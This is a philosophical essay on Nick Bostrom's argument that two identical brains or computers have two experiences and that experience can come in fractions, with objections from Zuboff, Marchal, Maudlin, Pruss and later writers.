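# Nick Bostrom's Argument That Duplicating a Brain Doubles Experience

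## Whether two identical brains have one experience or two

When two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there may be two experiences or only one, and a physical description of the brains does not settle which. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that there are two. He also argued for the stranger claim that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction, but most of the philosophical dispute is about the first claim.

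In Bostrom's case, two brains have the same number of neurons, connections and activity, and match down to single molecules and atoms. Each would have had a certain phenomenal experience if the other had never existed. Phenomenal experience is what it feels like to be in a mental state, such as the hurt of a pain. Bostrom assumes that experience supervenes on the physical, meaning there can be no difference in experience without a physical difference. Any pain in one brain therefore feels exactly the same in the other.

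The experiences are therefore qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they may or may not be numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. Two prints of a photograph are exactly alike but are still two prints, whereas the morning star and the evening star are the same planet. Supervenience allows either two matching experiences or a single experience with a redundant physical base. Duplication is Bostrom's name for the thesis that two exact copies of a conscious brain yield two numerically distinct streams of experience. Unification is the opposing thesis that the copies together yield only one.

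Bostrom sets personal identity aside. He points out that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, and that two people might literally share one, so the number of people does not determine the number of experiences. Later in the paper he also assumes a weak form of computationalism, on which a powerful enough computer running a suitable program would have experiences, but his argument about the two brains does not depend on that assumption.

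Bostrom argues that whether two identical brains have one experience or two affects what people ought to do and believe, and that these consequences may be part of what Duplication means. This is his answer to a hard-headed physicalist, who may feel that the question is only about words because both sides agree about every atom. In the abstract of an early draft, Bostrom described his argument as being "on ethical and epistemological grounds". The published abstract omits the phrase, but the arguments are still mostly of that kind.

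### Bostrom's four arguments

If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain to the world. If only the amount of pain matters morally, it is then not wrong to make the copy, or to torture someone whose brain ends up in a state that another brain is already in. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that a matching brain elsewhere could make torture less wrong, and he rejects Unification because it implies this.

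His next argument extends this to the whole universe, which is quite likely infinite, with infinitely many planets. Random local processes have a minute but nonzero chance of producing a human brain in any possible state. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) gives the example of a brain emerging from an evaporating black hole. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state therefore occurs somewhere with probability one, whatever anyone on Earth does. If Unification is true, and identical brains have only one experience between them, then every possible human experience already exists exactly once, and nobody can ever cause a pain or a pleasure. Bostrom concludes that Unification is false, since people surely can influence what experiences there are.

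Bostrom's argument from evidence starts with a Big World, a universe so large and random that every possible human observation occurs somewhere in it. Suppose two theories predict different temperatures for the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The first predicts about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure, and the second predicts 3.1. In a Big World, someone reads 2.7 K even if the second theory is true, if only because an instrument fails or a deluded brain condenses out of a gas cloud. The fact that someone somewhere has read 2.7 K therefore has a probability of about one on both theories and favours neither.

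Bostrom's 2002 remedy was to treat the evidence as "we read 2.7 K" and to add the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in the relevant class. Suppose a million observers take the measurement. If the first theory is true, 999,990 of them read 2.7 K and 10 read 3.1 K. If the second is true, those numbers are reversed. Someone who initially considers the two theories equally likely and reads 2.7 K should now give the first theory a probability of 0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.00001), or 99.999%.

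Under Unification, identical experiences count as one, however many brains have them. Suppose there are 500 distinguishable ways of experiencing a 2.7 K reading and 500 ways of experiencing a 3.1 K reading (the numbers are again invented). In a Big World all 1,000 experiences occur, whichever theory is true. Half of them are of 2.7 K on both theories, so the reading leaves the odds even, because a frequency is evidence for a theory only if it would have been different had the theory been false. Bostrom adds in a footnote that making the kinds unequal does not help. With 900 kinds of 2.7 K experience and 100 kinds of 3.1 K experience, the 2.7 K share is nine tenths on both theories, and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) is still one half.

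Finally, Bostrom argues that Unification has strange consequences. If it is true, whether your brain produces experience depends on brains in distant galaxies, or on brains that rotted millions of years ago. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it happens to enter a state found nowhere else in space and time, and stop two minutes later, when it enters a sequence of states that some other brain has already been through.

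### Zuboff's exchanged brains

Bostrom could find only one philosopher with an explicit view on the question, Arnold Zuboff, who held the opposite view. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff traces his view to 1961, when he was about to enter high school and was discussing an Arthur C. Clarke story about an infinite universe full of duplicates. A few weeks later he thought of the following case.

A mad scientist has removed your brain and placed it at the left end of an operating table, with a perfect duplicate at the right end. Electrodes give both brains the stimulation yours would have received in your head, so everything seems normal to you. The scientist then instantly swaps a quarter of your brain with the matching quarter of the duplicate. You have surely not moved to the other end of the table with that quarter, and it makes little sense to say that a quarter of you has. So you are still where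 you were. The same reasoning applies to the second, third and fourth swaps, so you have not moved by the end. Yet all the matter from each brain is now at the opposite end of the table. This outcome differs only in its history from one in which the scientist swapped the two brains whole, and in that case you *would* have moved.

Zuboff could not believe that a difference in history was enough to decide where you are. He concluded that there had been a single experience and a single subject all along, fully present in both brains. An experience, on this view, is like a novel and a brain is like a printed copy of it. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* on a shelf do not make two novels or two Hucks, and nobody harms the novel by cutting both copies down the spine and exchanging the halves. (This is the distinction between types and tokens, which matters again when the copies are running computations.)

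Bostrom replies that, on Duplication, there are two streams of experience at every moment of the procedure, one for each lump of brain matter. The number is the same whether the two brains have changed places or have stayed put and traded their contents.

Bostrom is right that there are two experiences. Zuboff mentions two ashtrays of the same design on a coffee table. If you swap their parts a quarter at a time, it becomes unclear which ashtray is which, but you never have a reason to count fewer than two. Zuboff anticipates the comparison and replies that a brain can be half here and half there, but a subject or an experience cannot. His argument depends on that premise, and he offers little support for it beyond its sounding natural. A defender of Duplication can say that history does decide which later stream is yours, or that the question has no sharp answer, and still count two. Zuboff's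 argument does leave a real puzzle about persons, which Bostrom had set aside.

Zuboff makes a further argument that Bostrom does not address. On the ordinary view, you exist only because the one right sperm cell out of some 200 million fertilized the egg, both at your own conception and at those of all your ancestors. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence required no such luck. Zuboff compares this to finding a thousand coins lying heads-up and having to decide whether they fell from a box of double-headed coins or a box of fair ones. The result is 2^1000 times likelier if the coins are double-headed. Whatever this argument is worth, its conclusion is about who you are. One subject could still have two indistinguishable experiences, so copying a brain in pain might double the pain even in a universe with a single subject.

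Zuboff still holds this view and has extended it to claim that all conscious life has a single subject, even where the experiences differ. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* includes an exchange with him and a passage from his book *Finding Myself* (2025), in which the trading of parts between duplicates is still among the arguments. He answers the objection that only people who exist can marvel at their luck, but Bostrom's reply does not come up in either the exchange or the passage.

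However, Zuboff's version of Unification weakens Bostrom's argument from oddity. The example of a brain whose experience switches off at 10:34 pm depends on the view that an experience belongs only to the first brain to realise it. On Zuboff's theory, the experience occurs equally in every brain that realises it, so yours would not stop. A milder oddity remains, since pricking your finger might not create any *new* pain.

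### Marchal's objection, and Unification with weights

Bruno Marchal (2008) responded to Bostrom's infinite-universe argument in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a message to an internet discussion list. Marchal thought Bostrom's defence of Duplication was valid if one grants the physicalist background, but he called the passage about ethics becoming void "not an argument, but wishful thinking." Dreadful consequences for ethics would not make the conclusion false.

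The charge against Bostrom is partly right. If the number of experiences is an objective fact, like the number of Jupiter's moons, then moral discomfort is poor evidence about it. Bostrom has to reply that it is not quite that sort of fact, and that the notion of "another experience" gets some of its meaning from its role in ethics. That position is respectable, but it makes Duplication look more like a well-motivated way of counting than a discovery about brains. The moral premise is also less universal than Bostrom supposes. Zuboff considered a conclusion much like the one that troubles Bostrom and was delighted by it. He reasoned that if your experience is one thing wherever it occurs, a meteorite that kills you does not end it, as long as it continues elsewhere in the universe.

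Marchal's alternative was that all experiences occur, but "in a relative way", with some histories rare and others common. Ethics survives because acts affect what is common. In his version, the weights belong to whole histories of computation, generated by a program that runs all possible programs in turn. He thought that Duplication would then follow from computationalism, but conceded that showing this would first require solving the "white rabbit" problem, which is roughly why experience is orderly when disorderly histories exist too. A defender of Unification can borrow the basic idea without the rest of his theory, by holding that each kind of experience exists only once but carries a weight that depends on how many brains have it.

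Such weights are enough for the argument from evidence. In the invented example, the 2.7 K experiences together would carry a weight of 0.99999 on the first theory and 0.00001 on the second, so the reading supports the first theory just as strongly as before. The weights also meet the condition in Bostrom's footnote, because they would have been different if the theory had been false. Bostrom could not object to weighting as such, because in a note to a later paper he accepts that, if quantum mechanics describes many branching worlds, each world's ethical importance should plausibly depend on its mathematical weight.

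Defenders of Unification have a harder time answering the ethical argument. Imagine a world whose only conscious inhabitant is one brain in pain. All the weight is on pain, and it still is after the brain is copied. Relative weights therefore cannot reflect the extra copy, which was Bostrom's opening case. A defender could switch to absolute weights, so that copying the brain raises the pain's weight from one to two. But "one pain of weight two" and "two pains" then lead to the same verdict on every question of what to do or believe. By Bostrom's own test for whether the dispute is more than verbal, this kind of Unification differs from Duplication only in name.

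Defenders of Unification have a simpler reply, because Bostrom allows that two people might share one experience. Suppose a torturer's victim comes to share a pain that already exists elsewhere. No new pain comes into being, but someone who was not in pain now is, and anyone whose ethics is concerned with people has every reason to object. That is why Bostrom limits his claim about copying to hedonistic grounds. This reply also answers the argument from evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption of 2002, you treat yourself as a random *observer*. If a million observers can share a handful of experiences, the proportions among observers stay the same, and 2.7 K readings are as good evidence as ever. Bostrom counted observers in the 2002 paper but counts experiences in the 2006 argument, and he does not defend the change. Zuboff cannot use this reply, since he merges the subjects too, but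 a more moderate defender of Unification can.

### One more pain in an infinite universe

Duplication has its own difficulty with infinity, which Bostrom has set out most fully. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) considers a world that contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, none of them smaller than some fixed size. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or removing a finite amount leaves an infinite total unchanged. People can add or remove only a finite amount, so no human act changes the total of pain or the total of pleasure. Any theory that judges acts by such totals then treats all acts as equally good, including causing a holocaust and preventing one. Bostrom had put drafts of the paper online in 2003 and 2005, so it was not an afterthought to the argument about brains.

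So the argument from the infinite universe establishes less than it seems to. Under Duplication, the torturer causes a pain that would not otherwise have existed, but the total amount of pain in the world does not increase. A hedonist who considers only totals therefore has no more basis for choosing between actions than under Unification. Ethics needs a further principle to guide action, which could take into account the additional pain that exists under Duplication.

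One candidate in *Infinite Ethics* is to judge acts by the changes they cause and ignore the total. By this rule, the torturer adds one pain if Duplication is true but changes nothing if plain Unification is true. Bostrom does not think the rule works by itself, because it requires people to do good even when doing so leaves the world no better. The expected value of an act also becomes undefined if one gives any nonzero probability to physical theories on which a person can affect infinitely many lives. Another candidate is to judge acts by their effect on the density of value, the net good per unit of space and time as the region grows without limit. No single person can change that density, so Bostrom suggests treating all the exact copies of an agent throughout the cosmos as one collective agent whose choices can.

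Later writers are more hopeful. Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending total-value theories to infinite worlds let people reason as if only the finite part they can affect existed. If so, Duplication implies, as Bostrom wanted, that one more brain in pain makes things worse. Defenders of plain Unification can't ignore the rest of the world in this way, because on their view whether a local act adds any pain depends on brains elsewhere. Amanda Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, defends a principle for comparing infinite worlds that contain the same agents, some of them better off in one world than in the other. The principle condemns torturing someone who would exist anyway, but it doesn't cover making a copy, which adds an agent. Judging that case still requires a view about whether a second identical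 experience makes the world any worse, and some philosophers doubt that it does.

The argument from evidence also has trouble with an infinite universe. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom assumes for simplicity that the number of observers is huge but finite, and he acknowledges in a footnote that every kind of observation occurs infinitely often in an infinite universe. On Duplication, there are then infinitely many readings of 2.7 K and infinitely many of 3.1 K, whichever theory is true, and the two sets can be paired one to one. To conclude that 2.7 K readings are common, one has to take proportions within larger and larger regions, so the result depends on how the observers are arranged in space as well as how many there are. Unification with relative weights needs the same method. Duplication is still more natural, because its proportions are proportions of experiences that exist, while the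 other view has to stipulate the weights, but this advantage is smaller than Bostrom claims in his 2006 paper.

Counting experiences by counting brains also assumes we know what a single brain is. In *The problem of the many minds*, published in the same volume of *Minds and Machines*, Bradley Monton and Sanford Goldberg (2006) argue from premises they consider reasonable that every working brain has infinitely many identical but numerically distinct minds. They assume that mental properties supervene on brain properties, that particles have some size, and that each particle consists of a continuum of persisting point-sized bits. If they are right, a brain in pain already has infinitely many pains, and copying it does not raise the number. The obvious reply is that overlapping bits of matter inside one skull do not ground separate experiences. But then Duplication needs a rule for when two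 physical bases are separate enough to count as two, and the case of two brains at opposite ends of a table is too clear-cut to provide one.

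## A running computer split into two copies

If copying a conscious brain creates a second experience, the second one must begin at some point in the copying. Bostrom looks for that point in a case where one computer becomes two by small steps. He now assumes computationalism and has the computer run a program that simulates both a mind and its world, so no outside input can make the copies differ. Two identical deterministic computers that start this program in the same state will remain in identical states as they run.

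Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires. As a signal runs along a wire, no current crosses an imaginary plane that divides the wire lengthwise down the middle. He slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire along this plane, then cuts along the sheet and moves the two halves far apart. Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate produces two computers that each run the whole program. The strength of the signals doesn't affect the computation, but Bostrom adjusts the power supply at the end so that each computer has the current and voltage of the original.

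The process starts with one experience and, if Duplication is true, ends with two. Imagining a plane through a wire does not change the wire, so the second experience does not begin at that step. It is also hard to see how it could begin when someone moves the two conductors apart, since they already work independently. The remaining possibility is that it begins when someone adds the insulation.

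The insulation removes a counterfactual dependence between the two halves of the computer. One part depends counterfactually on another if it would have behaved differently had the other done so, even if neither did. Before the sheet went in, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards it would not, and if the two half-computers received different inputs, each would work on its own. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence helps determine how many minds there are.

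Bostrom gets the same answer from the philosopher Colin Klein's 2004 account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a program it really runs. Klein's account relies on dispositions, such as a gate's disposition to pass or block a signal. As Bostrom applies it, the two halves of an uninsulated wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block current. Once the insulating sheet separates them, each half has its own dispositions, and each half-computer has a full set of working parts.

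But there may have been two experiences even before the sheet was inserted. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to conscious computers, raises this worry in a footnote. If the upper halves of the components go through the right states with the sheet in place, they also did so without it, so it is unclear what the sheet adds. Since you can divide a thick wire in any number of ways, this reasoning could multiply experiences as wildly as Monton and Goldberg's argument about particles did. Bostrom's requirement of independence prevents this, because halves that cannot do different things count only once.

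### One component at a time

The insulation could go in everywhere at once as a leaky film, which is how fractions of an experience arise, or one component at a time, which Bostrom calls Case 1.

If you split every gate and memory cell in two but join the outputs of each pair before they reach the next, the computer has twice as many gates, but its upper and lower halves are not independent. If you disconnect an upper gate, the lower one still carries the signal and the computation continues as before. You have doubled only single operations, such as turning a 1 into a 0 or reading out one bit. Bostrom holds that no experience could depend on something so simple, so this split does not double the experience.

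The split stretches can then grow longer, so that the two signals pass through two gates before they rejoin, then ten, then a large part of the machine. If the split also lasts fairly long relative to the computer's clock cycle, a stretch eventually becomes big enough to support some experience of its own. Bostrom's test is whether the added circuitry, insulated from the original, would have produced an experience if it had existed alone. If the doubled stretch handles vision and could have experiences by itself, the sight of a red apple exists twice while the sound of the rain outside exists once. The extra sight is a complete copy of one fragment of the stream of experience, no fainter than the original. As the splitting goes on, more of the stream is copied.

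The word "insulated" is important in this test. Your brain minus one neuron would presumably be conscious if it existed alone, but few people would want to count it as a second mind inside your whole brain. The test doesn't count it, because the smaller brain is neither added to the larger one nor insulated from it.

### An idle sheet

No current was crossing the plane where the sheet was inserted, so the signals run exactly as before. Yet on Bostrom's view, if the simulated mind is in pain, there are now two pains instead of one. Bostrom cites a paper that challenges claims of this kind, but only as further reading on implementation.

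In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) assumes that what a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time. He then asks how little a machine could do and still run a program. He begins with Klara, a clockwork computer that stores each bit as a full or empty water trough. He lines up the troughs in the order Klara visits them on one particular run.

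A second machine, Olympia, has an arm that travels down the line and fills or empties each trough just as Klara would. The arm alone computes nothing, since it would make the same movements whatever the troughs held. Maudlin therefore puts a float in each trough and chains it to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still at the matching stage of the run. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move, free that copy of Klara and stop the arm. Olympia would now respond correctly to any input, so it is running the program. On the original input, though, no float moves, so the arm goes down the line as before and the copies of Klara stay still.

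If running the program is enough for a toothache, then Olympia has one and the bare arm, which computes nothing, does not, even though the same things happen in both machines. Maudlin also lets the chains rust. At some moment they become too weak to free the clockwork, and on the same assumption the toothache must stop then, although the run goes on just as before. He compares this to a pinball table from which someone removes pins that the ball never touches. Other balls might now go elsewhere, but this ball's path and the explanation for it stay the same. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for experience.

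Tying experience to activity has some empirical support. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* repeats Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired. Nobody expects a drug to cause unconsciousness by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

The insulating sheet closely resembles one of the untouched pins, but Bostrom is in a better position than the defenders of Olympia. Maudlin allows that a silicon or hydraulic brain might be conscious and denies only that running the program guarantees it. Bostrom needs only some suitable computer to have experiences, so he can set up his case without answering Maudlin. Also, Maudlin's principle as he states it concerns whether a system has experience and what kind, while the sheet changes only the number of experiences.

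A barrier often changes how many things there are, even if nothing was crossing the place where it goes. For example, a watertight wall across a still pond makes two ponds. But the wall doesn't add any water, whereas Bostrom thinks the sheet adds pain. He doesn't explain how it could, beyond ruling out the other steps.

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) offers computationalists an answer to Maudlin's problem. On his account, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing it. A machine can run a program on some inputs without having the structure to handle the others. The unused machinery is then irrelevant, and experience can still depend on activity.

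This rescue is awkward for Bostrom, who had counted Klein's account as support. The upper half of a copper wire seems to have the same intrinsic properties whether it touches a sheet of plastic or more copper. If only intrinsic changes matter, inserting the sheet should not change the number of experiences. Bostrom could reply that two pieces of copper in contact along their whole length form one component with a single disposition. That is sensible for wires, but it makes the number of pains depend on what lies next to the active material, and Klein's reply was attractive because it made idle surroundings irrelevant.

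### The slicing problem

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* groups the copper wires with a later variant, the slicing problem, in which the computer runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two jets that arrive together collide and fall into the output pipe, while a single jet misses the output pipe and goes into a drain. Swapping the drain and the output makes a gate that outputs water only when exactly one jet arrives, and these two gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

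Each gate has the same shape throughout its depth, so a thin sheet down the middle divides every pipe and gate into two working copies. One button lowers and raises the sheet. When the sheet is down, food colouring in one half never reaches the other, though the machine holds no more water than before.

On the token reading, each separate run of a computation has its own experience. Pressing the button then creates a second mind, and pressing it again leaves only one. You could keep dividing the halves until the channels were too thin for water to flow properly. The paper that introduced the case calls this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". It predicts that some theorists will balk at the idea that such a simple act could create a rich experience, or that experience could double while the amount of matter stays the same. There may also be strange duties, such as never raising the sheet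 when there are two contented minds.

On the type reading, identical computations share one experience, so the button changes nothing. This is Unification applied to computers, and it runs into difficulty when the two halves start to differ. If the slightest difference creates a second experience, the exploit works again, because you could slice the machine many times and slightly alter each slice. If a second experience appears only at some threshold of difference, the exploit works once the halves differ by that much. The remaining option is that the second experience appears gradually, but anyone who holds this view has to explain what a fraction of an experience is and which half supplies it, when each differs from the other by the same amount.

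The type reading also has an ugly moral consequence. If Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in very similar but not identical computational states, nudging those states until they match would leave only one experience of suffering. If Carol's suffering was mild, it might even be right to make it worse so that it matches the others. This is Bostrom's torture argument in reverse, and it counts against Unification for the same reason. One can still reply, as before, that three people are suffering even if they share one pain, but someone who counts only experiences can't use that reply.

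The inventors' preferred solution is to deny that the material is irrelevant to consciousness. They look to theories that identify consciousness with the energy and configuration of a physical field, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. If you slice such a system in two, each half has less energy than the whole had, so the total amount of consciousness need not grow. It may also be impossible to cut a complicated field in any direction that leaves two working copies. A good theory would have to explain why experience is unified and has limits, and would preferably also explain why evolution made use of it. So far this is a direction for research rather than a theory.

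A defender of Duplication can accept nearly all of this. Two whole brains have twice the field energy of one, so such a field theory gives no reason to deny that they have two experiences. Even in the copper-wire case, Bostrom restores the full current to both computers, so on an energy-based view the amount of experience might double when he turns up the power rather than when he inserts the sheet. The slicing problem challenges computationalism, which Duplication does not depend on.

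Someone who holds both views has to accept the exploit, but it is less strange than it sounds. An anaesthetist also removes and restores a rich stream of experience by simple means. The water computer has to be thick enough to hold two working copies before anyone presses the button, so the material for the second copy was there from the start. It is also doubtful that more matter should mean more experience, since nobody supposes that a computer with thicker wires would feel more pain. But a defender of both views does have to accept that lowering the sheet on a mind in agony would be as bad as building a second machine in agony.

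### Pruss's third mind

Pruss (2004) argues in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* that even two minds far apart are hard to count. Functionalism is the view that a mind is any system whose parts, which Pruss calls boxes, have the right pattern of inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever they are made of. If a universe contains one mind, A, and someone makes a duplicate, A*, a long way off, then surely there are now two minds.

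A third system has boxes that are pairs, each consisting of one box from A and the matching box from A*. A pair is in a given state when both of its members are in that state. If the members ever differ, the pair counts as broken, and a system with a broken box counts as dead. Since A and A* never differ, the paired system goes through the same history as A. A functionalist must therefore call it a mind too, for a total of three minds. If the functionalist replies that a part of a mind cannot be a mind, then A and A* are not minds, and only the paired system is. Pruss thinks both answers are absurd and rejects functionalism.

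He considers many replies. One is that a mind cannot contain other minds. But if someone replaced a tiny part of your brain with a conscious homunculus, who reliably did that part's job and studied your brain in his spare time, both you and he would be conscious. Another is that the pairs are too scattered to be real boxes. But the parts of a box could communicate by radio, and a computer that simulates another may store the state of a single box across several memory chips.

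Perhaps the "broken" state is not really broken, because both halves would go on working. Pruss therefore adds a watcher called Black, who will blow up both A and A* if they ever diverge. They never do, so Black never acts, and it is hard to believe that his watching creates a mind.

The functionalist might also say that there is only one mind, because minds with the same history are the same mind. Pruss replies that A and A* could diverge tomorrow and would then plainly be two minds, and that the number of minds today should not depend on what happens tomorrow. This is a good argument about minds that last through time, but it is weaker against Unification about experiences, since two people could share a pain today and have different pains tomorrow.

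Bostrom's requirement of independence gives the right number, though he does not discuss Pruss. A and A* count separately because each can compute something different from the other. The paired system does not count as another, because it can do nothing that its members do not do and stops working as soon as they differ. The homunculus still counts because he can do many things other than his job.

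The same requirement of independence works reasonably well in a real case. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that clusters of graphics chips often interweave the computations for many chatbot replies. If one such computation would be conscious when run alone, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one, and he finds both positions coherent. The independence requirement supports counting many minds, because each reply depends on its own user's input.

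However, Pruss also defends a principle that conflicts with Bostrom's treatment of the sheet. He argues that tying minds' inputs and outputs together cannot change the number of minds if the ties never affect any of them. This principle can be extended to internal wiring. Suppose every component of a computer is linked to its counterpart in an identical computer in another city, so that any disagreement would be corrected at once, but the two never disagree and the links never do anything. Adding these links in effect reverses the insulation, so on Bostrom's account two experiences should become one. A torturer with two identical victims could then halve the amount of pain by installing equipment that never operates. That is nearly as hard to believe as the consequences for which Bostrom rejected Unification. He could avoid it by dropping the claim that counterfactual links decide the number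 of experiences, but he would then need another account of what the sheet does.

Pruss also imagines slicing an electronic mind in two. He gives every chip a twin, paints one of each pair red and the other blue, doubles the wires, and cuts the solder joints between the colours one by one. He sees no non-arbitrary answer to how many cuts it takes to make two minds, because the extra mind either thinks the same sophisticated thoughts about general relativity as the original or doesn't think at all. Bostrom's Case 1 suggests that the second mind could instead come into existence in fragments, although it is not obvious what a fragment of a thought about relativity would be like.

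Pruss admits that his argument works only if the boxes are deterministic. Suppose that, given a certain input, a box outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Two such boxes working independently agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the pair breaks in the other 18% of cases. The paired system no longer has the same organisation as A, so under functionalism it is not a third mind.

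## Computers with unreliable parts and fractions of an experience

Bostrom arrives at fractions of an experience by changing how insulation is added to the copper computer. In Case 1 it was added one component at a time. In Case 2 a sheet runs through every wire, memory register and logic gate from the start. The sheet is at first too thin to block any current, but it slowly thickens until it insulates perfectly. Bostrom models the partly thickened sheet as many random switches, each joining the upper and lower halves of a component. At any given moment, a switch lets a signal across with probability P. There is one computer when P is 1 and two when P is 0.

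For values in between, it matters how often the switches change. If each switch settles at random before the program starts and then stays as it is (Case 2a), some stretches of the machine are insulated and others are not, as in Case 1. A few changes during the run make no difference in principle, since you can apply the test from Case 1 to each stretch for as long as it stays insulated.

In Case 2b the switches change very often and P is fairly high. On a typical run, links are open all over the machine at every moment, so the two halves cannot act independently and there is only one experience. Very rarely, though, every switch will by chance stay off for the whole run, and the halves will be as separate as a perfect sheet would have made them.

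One could count two experiences on such a run, or one could hold that running a program takes a certain reliability, and that a machine which goes through the right states by chance only mimics a computation. Bostrom points out that if the second view is correct, duplication must come in degrees, because reliability does. Case 1 allowed a complete second copy of part of the stream, whereas here the whole stream would have a second copy to some degree. He asks whether we should then say that there are 1.78 experiences.

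### One computer that gets lucky

The same puzzle arises for a single computer with unreliable parts, so rejecting Duplication does not resolve it. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines one that follows this rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks its output at random. A computer built from such gates would almost always make an error somewhere in a long program. Bostrom considers the rare run in which every output is correct, and distinguishes three ways it could happen.

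In the first two, each component has a reliable core and a chance device that sometimes disables the core and sets the output instead. On one lucky run, which Bostrom labels Case 2b(i), no chance device disables a core. Every part does what it is disposed to do, so on Klein's account of implementation the computer runs the program. On another, Case 2b(ii), the devices disable some of the cores but happen to produce the outputs that those cores would have given. The computer goes through the same states, but some of the relevant dispositions are switched off, so Bostrom judges that it does not run the program.

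The third kind of component is probabilistic by nature, with no reliable mechanism underneath. If both inputs are 1, the gate outputs 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01. For any other inputs, it outputs 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. It makes no sense to ask whether a correct output came from the gate working or from luck, because the gate's only disposition is to be right 99% of the time.

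Suppose a run takes 1,000 operations, each with a 0.99 chance of coming out right. The chance that all of them come out right is 0.99 to the power 1,000, which is about 0.000043, or once in 23,000 runs. A program for a mind would need vastly more operations, so a perfect run would be much rarer. Case 2b(iii) is a lucky run on a computer whose parts are moderately probabilistic in this way.

Bostrom is asking how much experience there is on a run that has already gone right, which is a separate question from how likely such a run is. If the program were twice as long, a perfect run would happen only about once in 540 million tries, but the gates would be just as reliable, and he thinks the quantity of experience depends on their reliability. He gives no formula for this quantity. His figures of 0.85 minds and of a pain falling from 1 unit to 0.3 are illustrations.

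### From a gradual change to a fraction

Bostrom imagines a series of computers. The first has perfectly deterministic parts, the parts get slightly less reliable at each step, and in the last computer the outputs don't depend on the inputs. He considers a run of each computer in which all the outputs happen to be correct. The first computer plainly runs the program. So do the next few, because real computers run programs even though their components are never perfectly reliable. The last one does not run the program at all.

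As the gates become less reliable, the experience can't disappear piece by piece, as in Case 1, because the unreliability is the same everywhere and there is no reason for one fragment of the stream to exist rather than another. It would also be strange if, at some exact level of reliability, making the gates infinitesimally worse wiped out the entire stream. Bostrom concludes that experience comes in degrees that make no difference to what it is like. He considers calling this "intensity" but prefers "quantity", because an intense pain feels different from a mild one, and here nothing feels different. If one computer in the middle of the series has 0.85 of a stream of experience, two of them have 1.7 between them.

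An obvious objection is that an experience either occurs or doesn't. Bostrom replies that the physical basis changes gradually, so it would be arbitrary for the experience to change all at once. He adds that, given Duplication, there was already a question of how many copies of an experience exist, as well as whether it exists. He says there can be less pain even if the pain feels just the same, in the sense that there is less when one subject has a certain pain than when two do. He also says that a quantity of experience that need not be a whole number is formally no more mysterious than the length of a stick.

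This explains what a fraction of a pain would mean, and presumably how much it would matter, but not what makes it a fraction. When one of two sufferers recovers, you can point to the brain that is no longer in pain, but on the lucky run there is only one computer, and every step of the program took place. The explanation also depends on Duplication. As Bostrom points out, someone who believes in Unification also has to say something about the series of computers. But they have no familiar case in which the amount of pain decreases while the pain feels the same, so they have less reason to describe the series in terms of quantity.

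A critic could object at an earlier step. On their lucky runs, the best and worst computers in the series pass the same signals. If experience depends only on what a system does, as Maudlin assumed, then the reliability of the parts is irrelevant, and gradual changes in reliability would not produce gradual changes in experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* gives the usual reason for requiring more than the right sequence of states. You can match the changing positions of the atoms in a rock to the steps of any program, so if one matching sequence were enough, every rock would run every program. A device that produces 9 from 3 and 3 is multiplying only if it would also have given the right answer for other numbers.

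That is a good reason to deny that the worst computer runs the program. It is less clearly a reason to deny that the computer has the experience, and the survey notes that anyone who says experience depends on unrealised possibilities seems to need to explain how. Bostrom's argument for fractions of an experience therefore has the same weakness as his argument about the idle sheet of insulation.

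Bostrom also considers the view that in the middle cases it is indeterminate whether the computer runs the program. He does not try to refute this view, but says we could then treat fractional numbers of minds as a refinement of our concept of a mind, which lets us state truths that the original concept was too imprecise to express. For now this would only be of theoretical use, but people might one day build systems for which the fraction mattered ethically.

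Bostrom concedes more here than he suggests. If the fractions come from our making a concept more precise, we could have done so differently and got different fractions. Yet when he argued for Duplication, he insisted that an arbitrary verbal convention could not settle whether copying a brain adds pain. It is hard to see why a convention could settle whether a machine contains 0.3 of a pain or 0.6.

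### Intermediate or indeterminate

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) give the most developed recent defence of a similar idea in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of a cake and a memory of childhood. They imagine a system that starts without a brain and changes by tiny steps until it has one. Unless subjects are present all along or never exist, either a subject appears suddenly at one step or there are cases in between. They think a sudden appearance is very unlikely on almost any naturalistic theory. For example, if a state is conscious because the brain broadcasts it widely to other systems, there is no exact number of systems at which the broadcast becomes wide enough.

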